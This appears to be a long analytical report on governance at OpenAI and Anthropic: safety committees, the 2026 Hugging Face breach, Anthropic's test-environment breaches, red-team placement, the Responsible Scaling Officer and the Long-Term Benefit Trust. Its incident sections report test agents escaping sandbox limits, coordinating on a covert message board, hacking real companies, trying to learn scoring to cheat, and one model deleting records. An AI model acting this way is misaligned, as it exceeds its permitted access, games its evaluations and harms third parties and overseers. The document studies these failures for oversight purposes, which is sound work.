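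Having its own staff would help the committee check what it is told. California's agreement requires the company to give the nonprofit free access to the employees, models and research it reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. But Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. The nonprofit had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, and the committee's members were all part-time. Taylor testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

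The committee may have help that OpenAI has not announced. Employees borrowed from the company would understand the models, but they would later return to the managers whose work they had been checking. The nonprofit could afford to hire its own people. Not For Private Gain valued the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion, and the nonprofit planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year, mostly on other causes. A small team of testers would cost a tiny fraction of that, but they would need access to the company's models and computers.

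### Two requests for delay

When the restructuring went through, a critic told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter supplied some such evidence in May 2026, when he testified in the Musk trial that the committee had twice "formally requested" a delay to a model. He said that its questions and requests for data had held up releases many other times, and that the company had not pushed back.

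Kolter testified in open court, which gives his account some weight, but he was also a director of an organisation on trial and had reason to present its oversight as effective. Not For Private Gain, which quoted the transcript, welcomed the testimony but lacked details of when and why the committee had acted. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell how long the delays lasted or whether executives would have waited anyway.

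The lack of pushback could mean that Altman and his colleagues accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has asked only for delays that mattered little to them. A better test would be a launch that the chief executive strongly wanted, with customers waiting and a competitor about to release a similar model. There is no public account of the committee stopping such a launch.

### The pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

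The committee's role in the events of summer 2026 is mostly unclear. Not For Private Gain wrote in September that nobody outside knew whether the committee had played any role in the decisions before the Hugging Face attack, or whether staff had told it about earlier failures to contain agents. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation after the attack. The committee is a natural choice for this, but the investigation may have to cover what the committee itself knew. A member who had heard of the earlier failures and let the tests continue would be reviewing their own decision.

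OpenAI did not disclose who decided to pause some work on Astra in August. It is also unclear who later decided to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quoted the explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but the committee may have ordered the delay, endorsed a decision by the executives or heard about it afterwards. If the executives had already decided to wait, the delay would be evidence of their caution, but little evidence of whether the committee could have stopped them from releasing the model.

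OpenAI could clear up much of this in the public report on its mission that California requires at least once a year. The company had not published the first report by early September 2026, and the agreement does not require the report to cover the committee's decisions. California's attorney general can ask about those decisions directly, because the agreement makes senior company staff available to his office every quarter. His office may already know the answers, but the agreement does not require it to publish them.

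## The 2026 security incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

A research prototype that OpenAI was testing and never intended to release carried out most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. A power to delay launches therefore could not have prevented the attack. Anthropic's models also broke into other organisations' systems during tests. To prevent such cases, security staff would need authority over tests, including the power to refuse a risky set-up and to stop a run.

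### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in software. The testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to one another, but they obtained both, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report said the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. The prototype was behind most of this activity, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, also took part.

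In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. The three researchers concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would be scored, so that they could cheat on tasks they could not solve.

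Many of those tasks may have had no solution. There were 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. ExploitGym's creators have acknowledged that some tasks may be impossible. A reviewer of the test set-up could have asked OpenAI to leave out the suspect tasks, although they are not always easy to identify in advance.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, contained it, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alarm went off at OpenAI because agents had also been misusing its internal systems. OpenAI's investigators connected the two cases on 20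 July, and OpenAI announced its role the next day.

### What OpenAI's staff had already seen

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported, based on the company's own account, that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were exchanging messages through a shared software service. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

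On 4 July the agents used that service so heavily that it failed. The next day, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights over it. The responders took the service offline, closed the weaknesses they knew about and removed the credentials the agents had been using. The tests resumed on 7 July, and on 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

The leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), although one team had seen signs of it in May and responders had seen it in June. Security staff repaired the outage as they would after any break-in, without realising that agents from supposedly separate tests had been working together. OpenAI later concluded that such behaviour does not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists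 from several teams.

This is evidence for the closer integration that OpenAI's executives defend. If the people who understood the agents' behaviour had worked alongside the people repairing the service, someone might have connected the two observations. But on 27 June the responders already knew that agents were communicating and using the service to reach other systems. OpenAI did not explain why the responders thought the run could continue. They may have expected the rest of the test environment to contain the agents.

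### Anthropic's four breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a review of 141,006 test runs found that models had broken into the systems of three organisations since April. All three cases occurred in test environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds cybersecurity tests and helps run them. Anthropic told the models in its instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have access, and neither company knew it.

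In the most serious case, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack shared its name with a real one. The model attacked the real company in four runs and continued after recognising that the target was real. In the second case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped only when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic at first reached two of the three victims, and neither had detected the intrusion.

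Anthropic contrasted these incidents with OpenAI's because it had found them through its own review and considered them closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models. Its later disclosures weakened that contrast. While gathering records for METR, it found a fourth breach, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. It also withdrew its earlier explanation of the models' behaviour, concluding after further experiments that they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks.

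The later account also mentioned that Opus 4.7 had deleted records, which the July post had left out. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself in public and for extending its search to about 481 million transcripts, in which it found no further case as severe. But the first account had several omissions, all of which made the incidents look milder. Anthropic has since agreed to an independent investigation by METR, with access to its staff and confidential information.

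The incidents also complicate the case for moving tests from developers to outside organisations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during one of the institute's tests, for which it had deliberately given the model internet access. An outside tester has less reason to hide a bad result, but may be no better at containing the model, and the developer may find it harder to observe the test. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check the network before every evaluation and monitor each run as it happens.

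### Approval, monitoring and the power to stop

Neither company said in its account which person or office had approved the test set-ups. OpenAI said that internet restrictions varied by type of work and that it had balanced security against usefulness. It did not say who had accepted that balance for a highly capable model without its normal safeguards, or who allowed testing to resume on 7 July.

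Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, but did not disclose who was responsible for checking the connection. The company described its approach as a "blameless postmortem", a method that encourages staff to report mistakes by focusing on causes instead of individual fault. Anthropic could have protected individual staff in this way and still disclosed whether the decision belonged to research, security or a product team.

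The independent report on OpenAI does not settle the matter either. It is strong evidence of what the agents did, but it helps little in determining who allowed the tests. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of the company's models worth roughly $400,000. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and read agents' records in detail, but OpenAI's investigation process and planned remedies were outside their scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators stood by their conclusions, but acknowledged that they had made some drafting decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in.

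OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning. It ran them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, though it made that estimate after learning what to look for.

Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The runs that led to its four breaches each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In most of them, a person or program watching throughout would probably have had a chance to intervene.

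OpenAI's staff could evidently stop tests, because they took the compromised service offline on 5 July and ended the ExploitGym runs after the alarm on 19 July. It is less clear whether the on-call staff could have ordered a stop themselves in June. OpenAI wrote only that they "advised" that stopping was unnecessary. It later promised to "clarify decision rights" over pausing work and approving its restart, which suggests those rights had been unclear.

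OpenAI has since given responders that power for severe alerts, under its 30-minute rule. The rule is not yet fully automatic, although Fortune (2026) described it as triggering an automatic pause. OpenAI is still developing a system that would act if the responders did not.

Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day reviewers found the first suspicious records. It did not disclose who ordered the stop. It has since built a live filter that blocks an apparent escape attempt, ends the task and alerts a person, without anyone first having to persuade the researchers.

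Such filters still depend on how people respond to the alerts. Anthropic admitted that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, which left those environments in use for too long. The person who decides whether a warning is false should therefore not also be responsible for finishing the experiment on time. The same applies to the decision to restart a test. OpenAI's security team repaired the weaknesses it had found before the July restart, but someone with the power to refuse the restart might also have asked how the agents had been using those weaknesses.

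### California's complaint

In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and its company, and announced the suit in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its factual allegations on "information and belief", which means that he believes them but has not yet proved them in court.

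Bonta alleges that the attack resulted from a culture at OpenAI that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies, used a flawed environment without proper oversight to test models it knew were dangerous, and misled the public by claiming that it strictly controlled such tests.

OpenAI had already accepted part of this criticism in its August account of the incident, writing that the incident "should never have occurred" and that some early signals should have triggered a faster response. But while Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", OpenAI described an unusual combination of events in an environment it had tested, with agents exploiting previously unknown weaknesses.

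The two sides also disagree about who discovered OpenAI's involvement. Bonta writes that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. But in its technical report, OpenAI credited the discovery to its own alarm on 19 July and the investigation that followed, during which it contacted Hugging Face.

The warnings of May and June support Bonta's claim that OpenAI could have foreseen trouble, but they are weaker evidence for his claim about culture. An engineer who lets a test continue may be doing so because a manager wants the results, or may have misjudged the danger. Messages between the people involved could show which it was, and the lawsuit may make some of them public.

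Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI reported the number to his office, but "lost control" is the complaint's wording. The total is hard to judge without knowing how serious each incident was, since an agent opening a forbidden web page and an agent breaking into a company might each count as one incident.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give his office details of the full set of incidents and answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If he is right, even a state official who has subpoena powers and was promised access to senior staff in the 2025 agreement has struggled to learn what happened in the company's tests.

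### Staff on loan

Anthropic had moved people into security work before it discovered the breaches. In early April its security team began directing a company-wide effort to strengthen defences. This effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. The company temporarily reassigned roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Product teams paused most new features, and some researchers moved from model training to safeguards.

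Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer. This is unusually strong evidence of a security team influencing commercial work, because Anthropic's security staff had apparently persuaded the company to give up new features for a time before a public scandal forced it to.

Nevertheless, the effort overlooked testing by outside partners. More engineers did not help with this risk because nobody had assigned it to them. The January breach had already happened, and the earliest of the other three dated from April. Anthropic later acknowledged that this work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

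In late November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, would move to safety and security projects. Dozens of technical staff had already moved. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

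OpenAI also redirected staff to security, safety and alignment after the Hugging Face attack, and put significantly more computing power into monitoring. It described the costs and delays to its research as significant.

Executives who can move staff to security in a week can also move them back. An engineer on loan has reason not to annoy the product manager she will return to. That manager will want her back early when a rival releases a better model. Anthropic's conditions for returning staff offer some protection, as long as the product teams cannot relax them.

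A protected budget would guarantee the security team a minimum number of permanent staff and a minimum share of computing power for several years. The board could set both minimums, and the chief executive could raise them but not cut them without the board's consent. Security managers could then hire specialists and keep monitors running after public attention faded. The team's computing power would have to grow with the company's total, unlike the amount OpenAI once promised its Superalignment group.

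Even with such a budget, executives would still need the power to move people in an emergency. No ordinary security budget would have allowed for 150 extra engineers in April 2026, and managers might have used a rigid one to argue that security had already received its share. The minimum would matter most in quiet years, when nobody has recently been hacked and a new product seems more urgent.

It would also have had a limited effect on the events of that summer. OpenAI already had monitors that could read its agents' reasoning. A guaranteed supply of computing power might have encouraged it to run them on cybersecurity tests, but OpenAI has not said that cost was why it didn't. The responders who let the June run continue had enough information to question it, but they needed either a clear rule for stopping a run or the judgement to use the authority they had.

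### Aschenbrenner's memo

A dispute about security at OpenAI had reached its board years earlier. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered the company's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details about its technology. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher in the Superalignment group, wrote a memo and shared it with board members, arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets.

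OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024, accusing him of leaking information. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company had earlier given him a formal warning for taking the memo to the board, and that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his departure. It also disputed his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the 2023 breach and told the board about it before he joined.

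Outsiders cannot tell which account of the dismissal is right. But a security chief whom only the board could dismiss could warn the directors without the personal risk a researcher takes by bypassing his managers. The directors would also find it easier to judge a warning from someone who reported to them regularly than a single memo that management disputed.

### Standards from outside the company

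Even a well-protected security chief works for the company whose defences she is judging. *Securing AI Model Weights*, which the research organisation RAND published in 2024, offers a scale that outsiders could also use to judge those defences. Its five security levels are based on the attackers a developer should be able to resist, from amateurs to the most capable state hackers. RAND thought developers could not yet reach the highest level and would need help from national security agencies to do so.

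An outside body could publish each developer's level on such a scale and leave customers to respond. A government could buy only from developers at or above a certain level, although it would then be both their customer and their inspector. A regulator with licensing powers could forbid a developer to train a more capable model until its security had caught up. This would take the final decision away from the company's executives, but the regulator would need enough specialists to know whether the defences worked.

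RAND designed its scale mainly to prevent the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. In the 2026 incidents, the models attacked from inside test environments, and in Anthropic's cases they used a connection that someone had left open. Such incidents could happen even at a developer that protects its weights very well. An inspector would therefore also have to examine the tests, including those run by contractors, and check who on duty at night has the authority to stop a test.

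## Anthropic's red team, scaling officer and trust

OpenAI kept its assessors close to its researchers, while Anthropic put the staff who test for dangerous capabilities in its policy organisation, alongside its lobbyists, until it moved them out in March 2026. Anthropic's scaling officer shares the final decision on risky models with the chief executive, and a trust chooses most of the company's directors.

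### A red team in the policy organisation

A red team plays the attacker to find weaknesses in a defence. Companies usually use one to test their protection against intruders. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team tries to find out what harm someone could do with the company's models, and what later models might make possible. Logan Graham has led it since November 2022.

*Inside the Anthropic 'Red Team' tasked with breaking its AI models* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the team had about 15 researchers in 2025 and belonged to the policy division under Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders. In a job advertisement from that year, Anthropic likewise described "a technical research team within the Policy team" whose everyday work included briefing governments. Other safety teams, such as the one that trains Claude to refuse harmful requests, reported to the company's technical leaders.

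Clark told Goldman that the placement was a "very intentional decision". He wanted the team to produce evidence for public debate as well as for the company's own choices, and Anthropic expected its researchers to publish what they found. Graham knew of no other team with that task. The work already had a political side in 2023, when *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* described Anthropic's early tests and linked them to testing commitments announced at the White House five days earlier.

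The team's results also led Anthropic to launch Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. Earlier, Anthropic had held back Claude 3.7 Sonnet for ten days because the team could not be sure the model was safe, according to Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room*. That account is second-hand, but if it is right, a team under the head of policy could still delay a product, at least briefly.

### Closeness and distance

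The case for keeping assessors near policy staff is that warnings reach officials quickly. A policy team knows which official deals with biological weapons and what that official can do about them. It may also be able to arrange help that a research department could not. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, to test whether its models would reveal sensitive nuclear information. The models did not, and the two organisations then built a tool that flags dangerous conversations about nuclear technology.

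The argument for separating the red team from Anthropic's commercial and policy functions is that its findings also help the company. Jen Weedon, who researches red teaming at Columbia University, told Goldman that the team's placement probably gave Anthropic leverage in Washington and that it showed how talk of safety "doubles as strategy". Clark expected the team's work to lead eventually to a far larger market for AI, though he said its main purpose was to learn about safety.

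A team that runs thousands of tests has to choose which to write up, and a policy chief preparing for a hearing may prefer the ones that support his argument, even if no one falsifies a result. Clark told Goldman that Anthropic's prediction to the White House of "really powerful systems by late 2026 or early 2027" came directly from the kinds of tests the team was running. He trusted the tests because Anthropic had never published them, so no model could have learned the answers in training. That is a good reason to keep a test secret, but the secrecy also meant that officials had to take the head of policy's word for the evidence behind his own company's forecast. An outside assessor with access to the same tests could have checked that evidence for them.

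The team's published record is more balanced than its critics might expect. In *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), Anthropic reported that its models were approaching or exceeding undergraduate skill in cybersecurity and had expert-level knowledge in parts of biology, but still fell short of the company's thresholds for serious danger. Keane Lucas, a researcher on the team, gave a talk at a hackers' convention about Claude's failures as well as its successes. In some contests, the model had made up the secret codes it was supposed to find.

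These examples count against the idea that the team published only alarming results, but they do not settle the question, because outsiders do not know what it left out. Some omissions are necessary, such as instructions for making a pathogen. But someone who both decides what is too sensitive to publish and runs the lobbying can withhold an inconvenient result and give a reason that no outsider can check.

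### The move to the Anthropic Institute

In March 2026 Anthropic announced the Anthropic Institute, a research organisation within the company. It combined the Frontier Red Team with a team that studies how people use AI and another that studies its effects on the economy. Clark became its leader, with the title Head of Public Benefit. Sarah Heck, previously head of external affairs, took over the public policy team, which would press the company's views on matters such as export controls, energy prices and the transparency of AI models.

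The move was useful because the person who sets the red team's priorities and judges its staff no longer runs the lobbying. If Heck wants an alarming result published the week before a vote on export controls, she has to ask another department, which can refuse. However, Anthropic did not announce any rule about what she may ask for or whether her staff see results before publication.

Other things stayed the same. Clark, who had led both the assessors and the lobbyists, moved with the assessors. The Institute promised to report "candidly" on what the company was learning, and it was hiring analysts to "broadcast" its work. In November 2026 the team's web page, Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, still had a section headed "Bridging research and policy", which described turning technical findings into evidence for officials and industry.

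Giving officials evidence is different from lobbying them, but Graham has done some advocacy too. He testified before a US House committee in December 2025, when his team was still in the policy organisation. In July 2026, four months after the move, he publicly called for safety standards across the industry, which Revell (2026) reported under a headline that credited the whole company, *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*. Graham may well be right, and he has good reason to want standards after watching models break into computers. But Heck's team also lobbies on model safety, so a sceptical senator would see two Anthropic departments making similar requests.

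The red team's distance from commercial and policy work matters even more when the team writes about a competitor. Its page lists an article on "the spread of advanced cyber capabilities" and GLM-5.3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Officials need to know what such models can do, and few organisations are better able to test them. But the article could also help Heck's team argue for tighter export controls, and GLM-5.3 competes with Claude. Readers would have more reason to trust the article if an outside laboratory had repeated the tests.

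Clark has more influence than an ordinary department head would, which helps the assessors. He is one of seven founders who together control most shareholder votes, so the chief executive cannot easily ignore him in an argument about a launch. But he also has a great deal of money at stake. He was still leading the Institute when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and he kept about 239 million of his own shares, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

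The Institute began with around 30 people, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society*. Anthropic had employed roughly 2,300 at the end of 2025. Clark said at the time of the launch that he had "no concerns" about research funding, although Anthropic was suing 17 federal agencies over its classification as a supply-chain risk. He may have been right, but Anthropic announced no minimum budget for the Institute, and a later chief executive could shrink it without breaking any public promise.

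The move also did not settle how separate the assessors should be from the people who build the models. In the biography he gave Congress, Graham (2025) described himself as responsible for "evaluating and enhancing" advanced capabilities. "Enhancing" may only mean that testers have to bring out everything a model can do before they can measure it. If it means that the team helps make Claude more capable, its members are partly assessing their own work.

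### Claude Mythos and the product unit

The red team's findings do not determine how Anthropic releases a model. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. The company gave access to more than 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Nvidia, to help them strengthen their defences, and named this limited release Project Glasswing.

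Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) attributed the decision to Anthropic Labs, a unit set up in January to develop experimental products. Mike Krieger, the former chief product officer, and Ben Mann, the former lead product engineer, led the unit. By this account, product executives were in charge of the company's most sensitive dual-use release.

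They made a cautious choice, which is evidence that product staff don't always want the widest possible launch. The choice may have been easier because it didn't conflict with business goals. Large companies were getting early access to a powerful tool, and some might later pay for more. A finding that no customer should have the model would have been harder for a unit whose job is to turn new capabilities into products.

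Observer may also have confused running the release with approving it. Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve releases.

### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The officer is responsible for carrying out Anthropic's safety framework. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, she interprets the rules in doubtful cases and makes sure there are enough resources to follow them. She also reviews major contracts, including partnerships to deploy Claude, which gives her a chance to object before the sales team promises a partner something the policy does not allow.

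Her most important power is over training and release. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts write a Risk Report that describes their test results, the safeguards in place and the company's reasons for thinking the benefits justify the remaining risk. Other employees criticise the draft. The chief executive and the officer then make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans to develop or release models.

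On a natural reading, the chief executive and the officer must both agree, so the officer has a veto. That would be considerably more power than OpenAI gives its Safety Advisory Group, which can only make recommendations. But the policy does not specify what happens if the two disagree, who appoints the officer, how long she serves or who can dismiss her. It describes her only as a designated member of staff. If the chief executive can dismiss her at will, her veto is weak. Anthropic could fix this by adding one sentence that allows only the board to appoint or remove her.

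Google DeepMind relies on internal review councils. A chief executive can get rid of a single officer's objection by replacing that person, but cannot do the same with a council. But a council also spreads responsibility, and members who run other parts of the company may be reluctant to block a colleague's project when they will need that colleague's support for their own. Goldman reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind's red team sat closer to technical security and research than Anthropic's did. That kept the testers further from the lobbyists but nearer to the people whose models they were testing, which created a different conflict of interest.

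### Who changes the rules

Anthropic's officer also helps write the rules she applies. She and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Roughly once a year, outsiders commissioned by Anthropic check whether the company has followed its main procedures, but they do not judge whether its decisions were good.

Anthropic's July 2026 revision of its threshold for automating AI research illustrates the problem. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and Anthropic must obtain an outside review of a Risk Report covering such a model if the public version omits important information. Under the revision, a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools have made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been, but the overall rate of progress is constant or slowing.

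Anthropic's reasoning is defensible. The threshold is supposed to mark the point at which AI begins to improve itself at an increasing rate, and a steady rate suggests that this has not happened. But the new definition also makes outside review compulsory in fewer cases. The policy's procedure made the chief executive and the officer responsible for proposing the change, and the reviewers would examine their decisions.

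On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees with the skill to steal a model. It released Claude Opus 4 under that standard later that month. Anthropic argued that the danger in biology came mainly from large numbers of users getting around its filters, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to it. That may be correct, but a security specialist who disagreed would have been objecting to the launch date as well as the rule.

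### What version 3.0 changed

When version 3.0 of the policy took effect in February 2026, the officer lost a valuable argument for stopping a model. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally promised to pause developing and deploying its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger. The officer could cite that promise, and a chief executive who overruled her would have been breaking a public commitment.

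Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company explained why in version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a light revision released in April. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while the others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

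Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations involving highly capable models. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have contained the risk. It will then wait until its own protections are at least as good. Anthropic warns that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies.

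In other cases the officer has to persuade the chief executive on the merits. Anthropic has said it can still pause whenever it thinks it should, and it postponed training its next model in November 2026 though no rule obviously required it to. A fixed rule can also be a bad one, and an officer may do better with room for judgement than with a promise the company would abandon under pressure. But she is in a weaker position than before if the chief executive wants to go ahead and a rival has just released something similar.

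Version 3.0 did add a check for that kind of case. A developer may argue that its model adds little danger because competitors' models would create most of that danger anyway. If this argument plays a major part in a decision to proceed, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. The policy does not specify who decides whether it played a major part. If the chief executive and the officer decide, they can affect whether anyone else gets a vote.

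### Reporting a breach

Staff who think that Anthropic has broken its policy can also now report it to more people. Under the 2025 text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, they could notify the officer anonymously, which was awkward if the officer had approved the decision they were complaining about. Now they can choose between several recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member.

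The company must investigate promptly and protect the person who complained from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update that includes complaints the company found to be unsubstantiated, so managers cannot hide a complaint from the board by dismissing it. Anthropic's (2026) updated reporting rules also gave employees a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation. This is useful for a junior engineer who has noticed something odd but is not ready to accuse anyone.

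The scaling policy has no similar provision for complaints about the chief executive. An employee who believes the chief executive pressed the officer to approve a model can report it to another executive, but that executive probably works for him too.

In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed some breaches of its own rules. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. It judged the danger from these lapses to be minimal. It also extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six, because the shorter one had led to rushed work. These failings were small and easy to admit, so the disclosures show only that the company keeps track of its rules, not how it would treat a complaint that threatened a major launch.

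Employees are also less able to check the Risk Reports than they were in the spring. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised to share the complete reports with all staff who had ordinary clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 people and gives the rest a version with minimal cuts. The company had about 5,300 employees by the end of September, according to thezvi, so 200 would be less than 4% of them. Anthropic's reason was security, since some of the information could help a thief or a competitor. But fewer people can now notice if a report understates a danger, and a researcher outside the chosen group may not know what is missing.

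### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The board of directors sits above the officer and the chief executive. Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to prevent shareholders' interests from dominating the board. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company and with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security. They can appoint and remove four of the seven directors.

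Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. Under the prospectus, the seven founders hold a single special share through a company named Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Each founder has one vote on how to use it, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes. The founders also own ordinary shares, which Financial Express puts at 1.6% of the total vote for each founder. If all seven voted together, they would have roughly 61% of the vote.

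Outside investors therefore cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes. According to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, Anthropic said the structure has no direct precedent among public companies and warned investors that their interests might differ from those of the founders and the trust. The founders' special share keeps its voting power no matter how many new shares the company issues.

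The company defends the arrangement by saying its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The filing also includes a warning that the arrangement could lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests. That is an advantage for security and dual-use work, because no investor can vote the founders out for holding back a dangerous model for six months.

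The arrangement helps less if the founders themselves are in a hurry. thezvi reads Anthropic's plan as depending on using AI to improve AI, with the prospectus warning that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals. Executives who believe that have a strong reason to keep training new models, whatever shareholders think. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces their personal gain from a rising share price but not their wish to win. The four directors appointed by the trust would then have to resist them.

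### How far the trust can restrain the founders

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the structure was among the most interesting experiments in corporate governance he had seen. He also called it "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five people. The founders helped select the first trustees, who may therefore understand and share the company's mission, or may be reluctant to oppose the people who chose them.

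According to Stokel-Walker, changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties. This protects the trust from any single group, including outside investors. But thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust with the support of employees, who hold a special class of shares for voting on certain matters. The number of votes each employee has depends almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This probably gives the most influence to long-serving staff with large holdings, many of whom will know the founders well.

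Many employees joined Anthropic because of its concern with safety, and they might refuse to help the founders override trustees who had warned of a serious danger. But OpenAI also had a public mission, and its staff overwhelmingly sided with their chief executive against the board in 2023. Before any confrontation, the trustees have to consider whether employees would side with them, and they may avoid a confrontation they expect to lose.

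According to thezvi, the founders' special share and the employees' shares eventually expire, and the trust will be in charge once enough founders have left. He expects that to happen well after the period when Anthropic expects the most powerful AI to arrive. If he is right, the trust will have its greatest power only after the most important decisions have been made.

Some directors also have money at stake. Reed Hastings, Anthropic's lead independent director and a co-founder of Netflix, owns a small number of shares. Financial Express reported that a charitable fund he established had expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares in the public sale. Money in such a fund goes to charity, so Hastings would not profit personally from the fund's shares. Still, Anthropic applies a stricter standard to the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports, whose organisations must not have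 any financial interest in the company.

Even without a confrontation, the trust's influence on a particular model is limited. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had found nothing in the prospectus that explicitly says who makes the final decision on releasing a powerful but potentially dangerous model. OpenAI's safety committee has express power to halt a release, but Anthropic's trustees can vote on a Risk Report only when the company relies heavily on the argument about its competitors. Otherwise they would have to act through the directors they appoint, who could replace the chief executive or tell him to wait.

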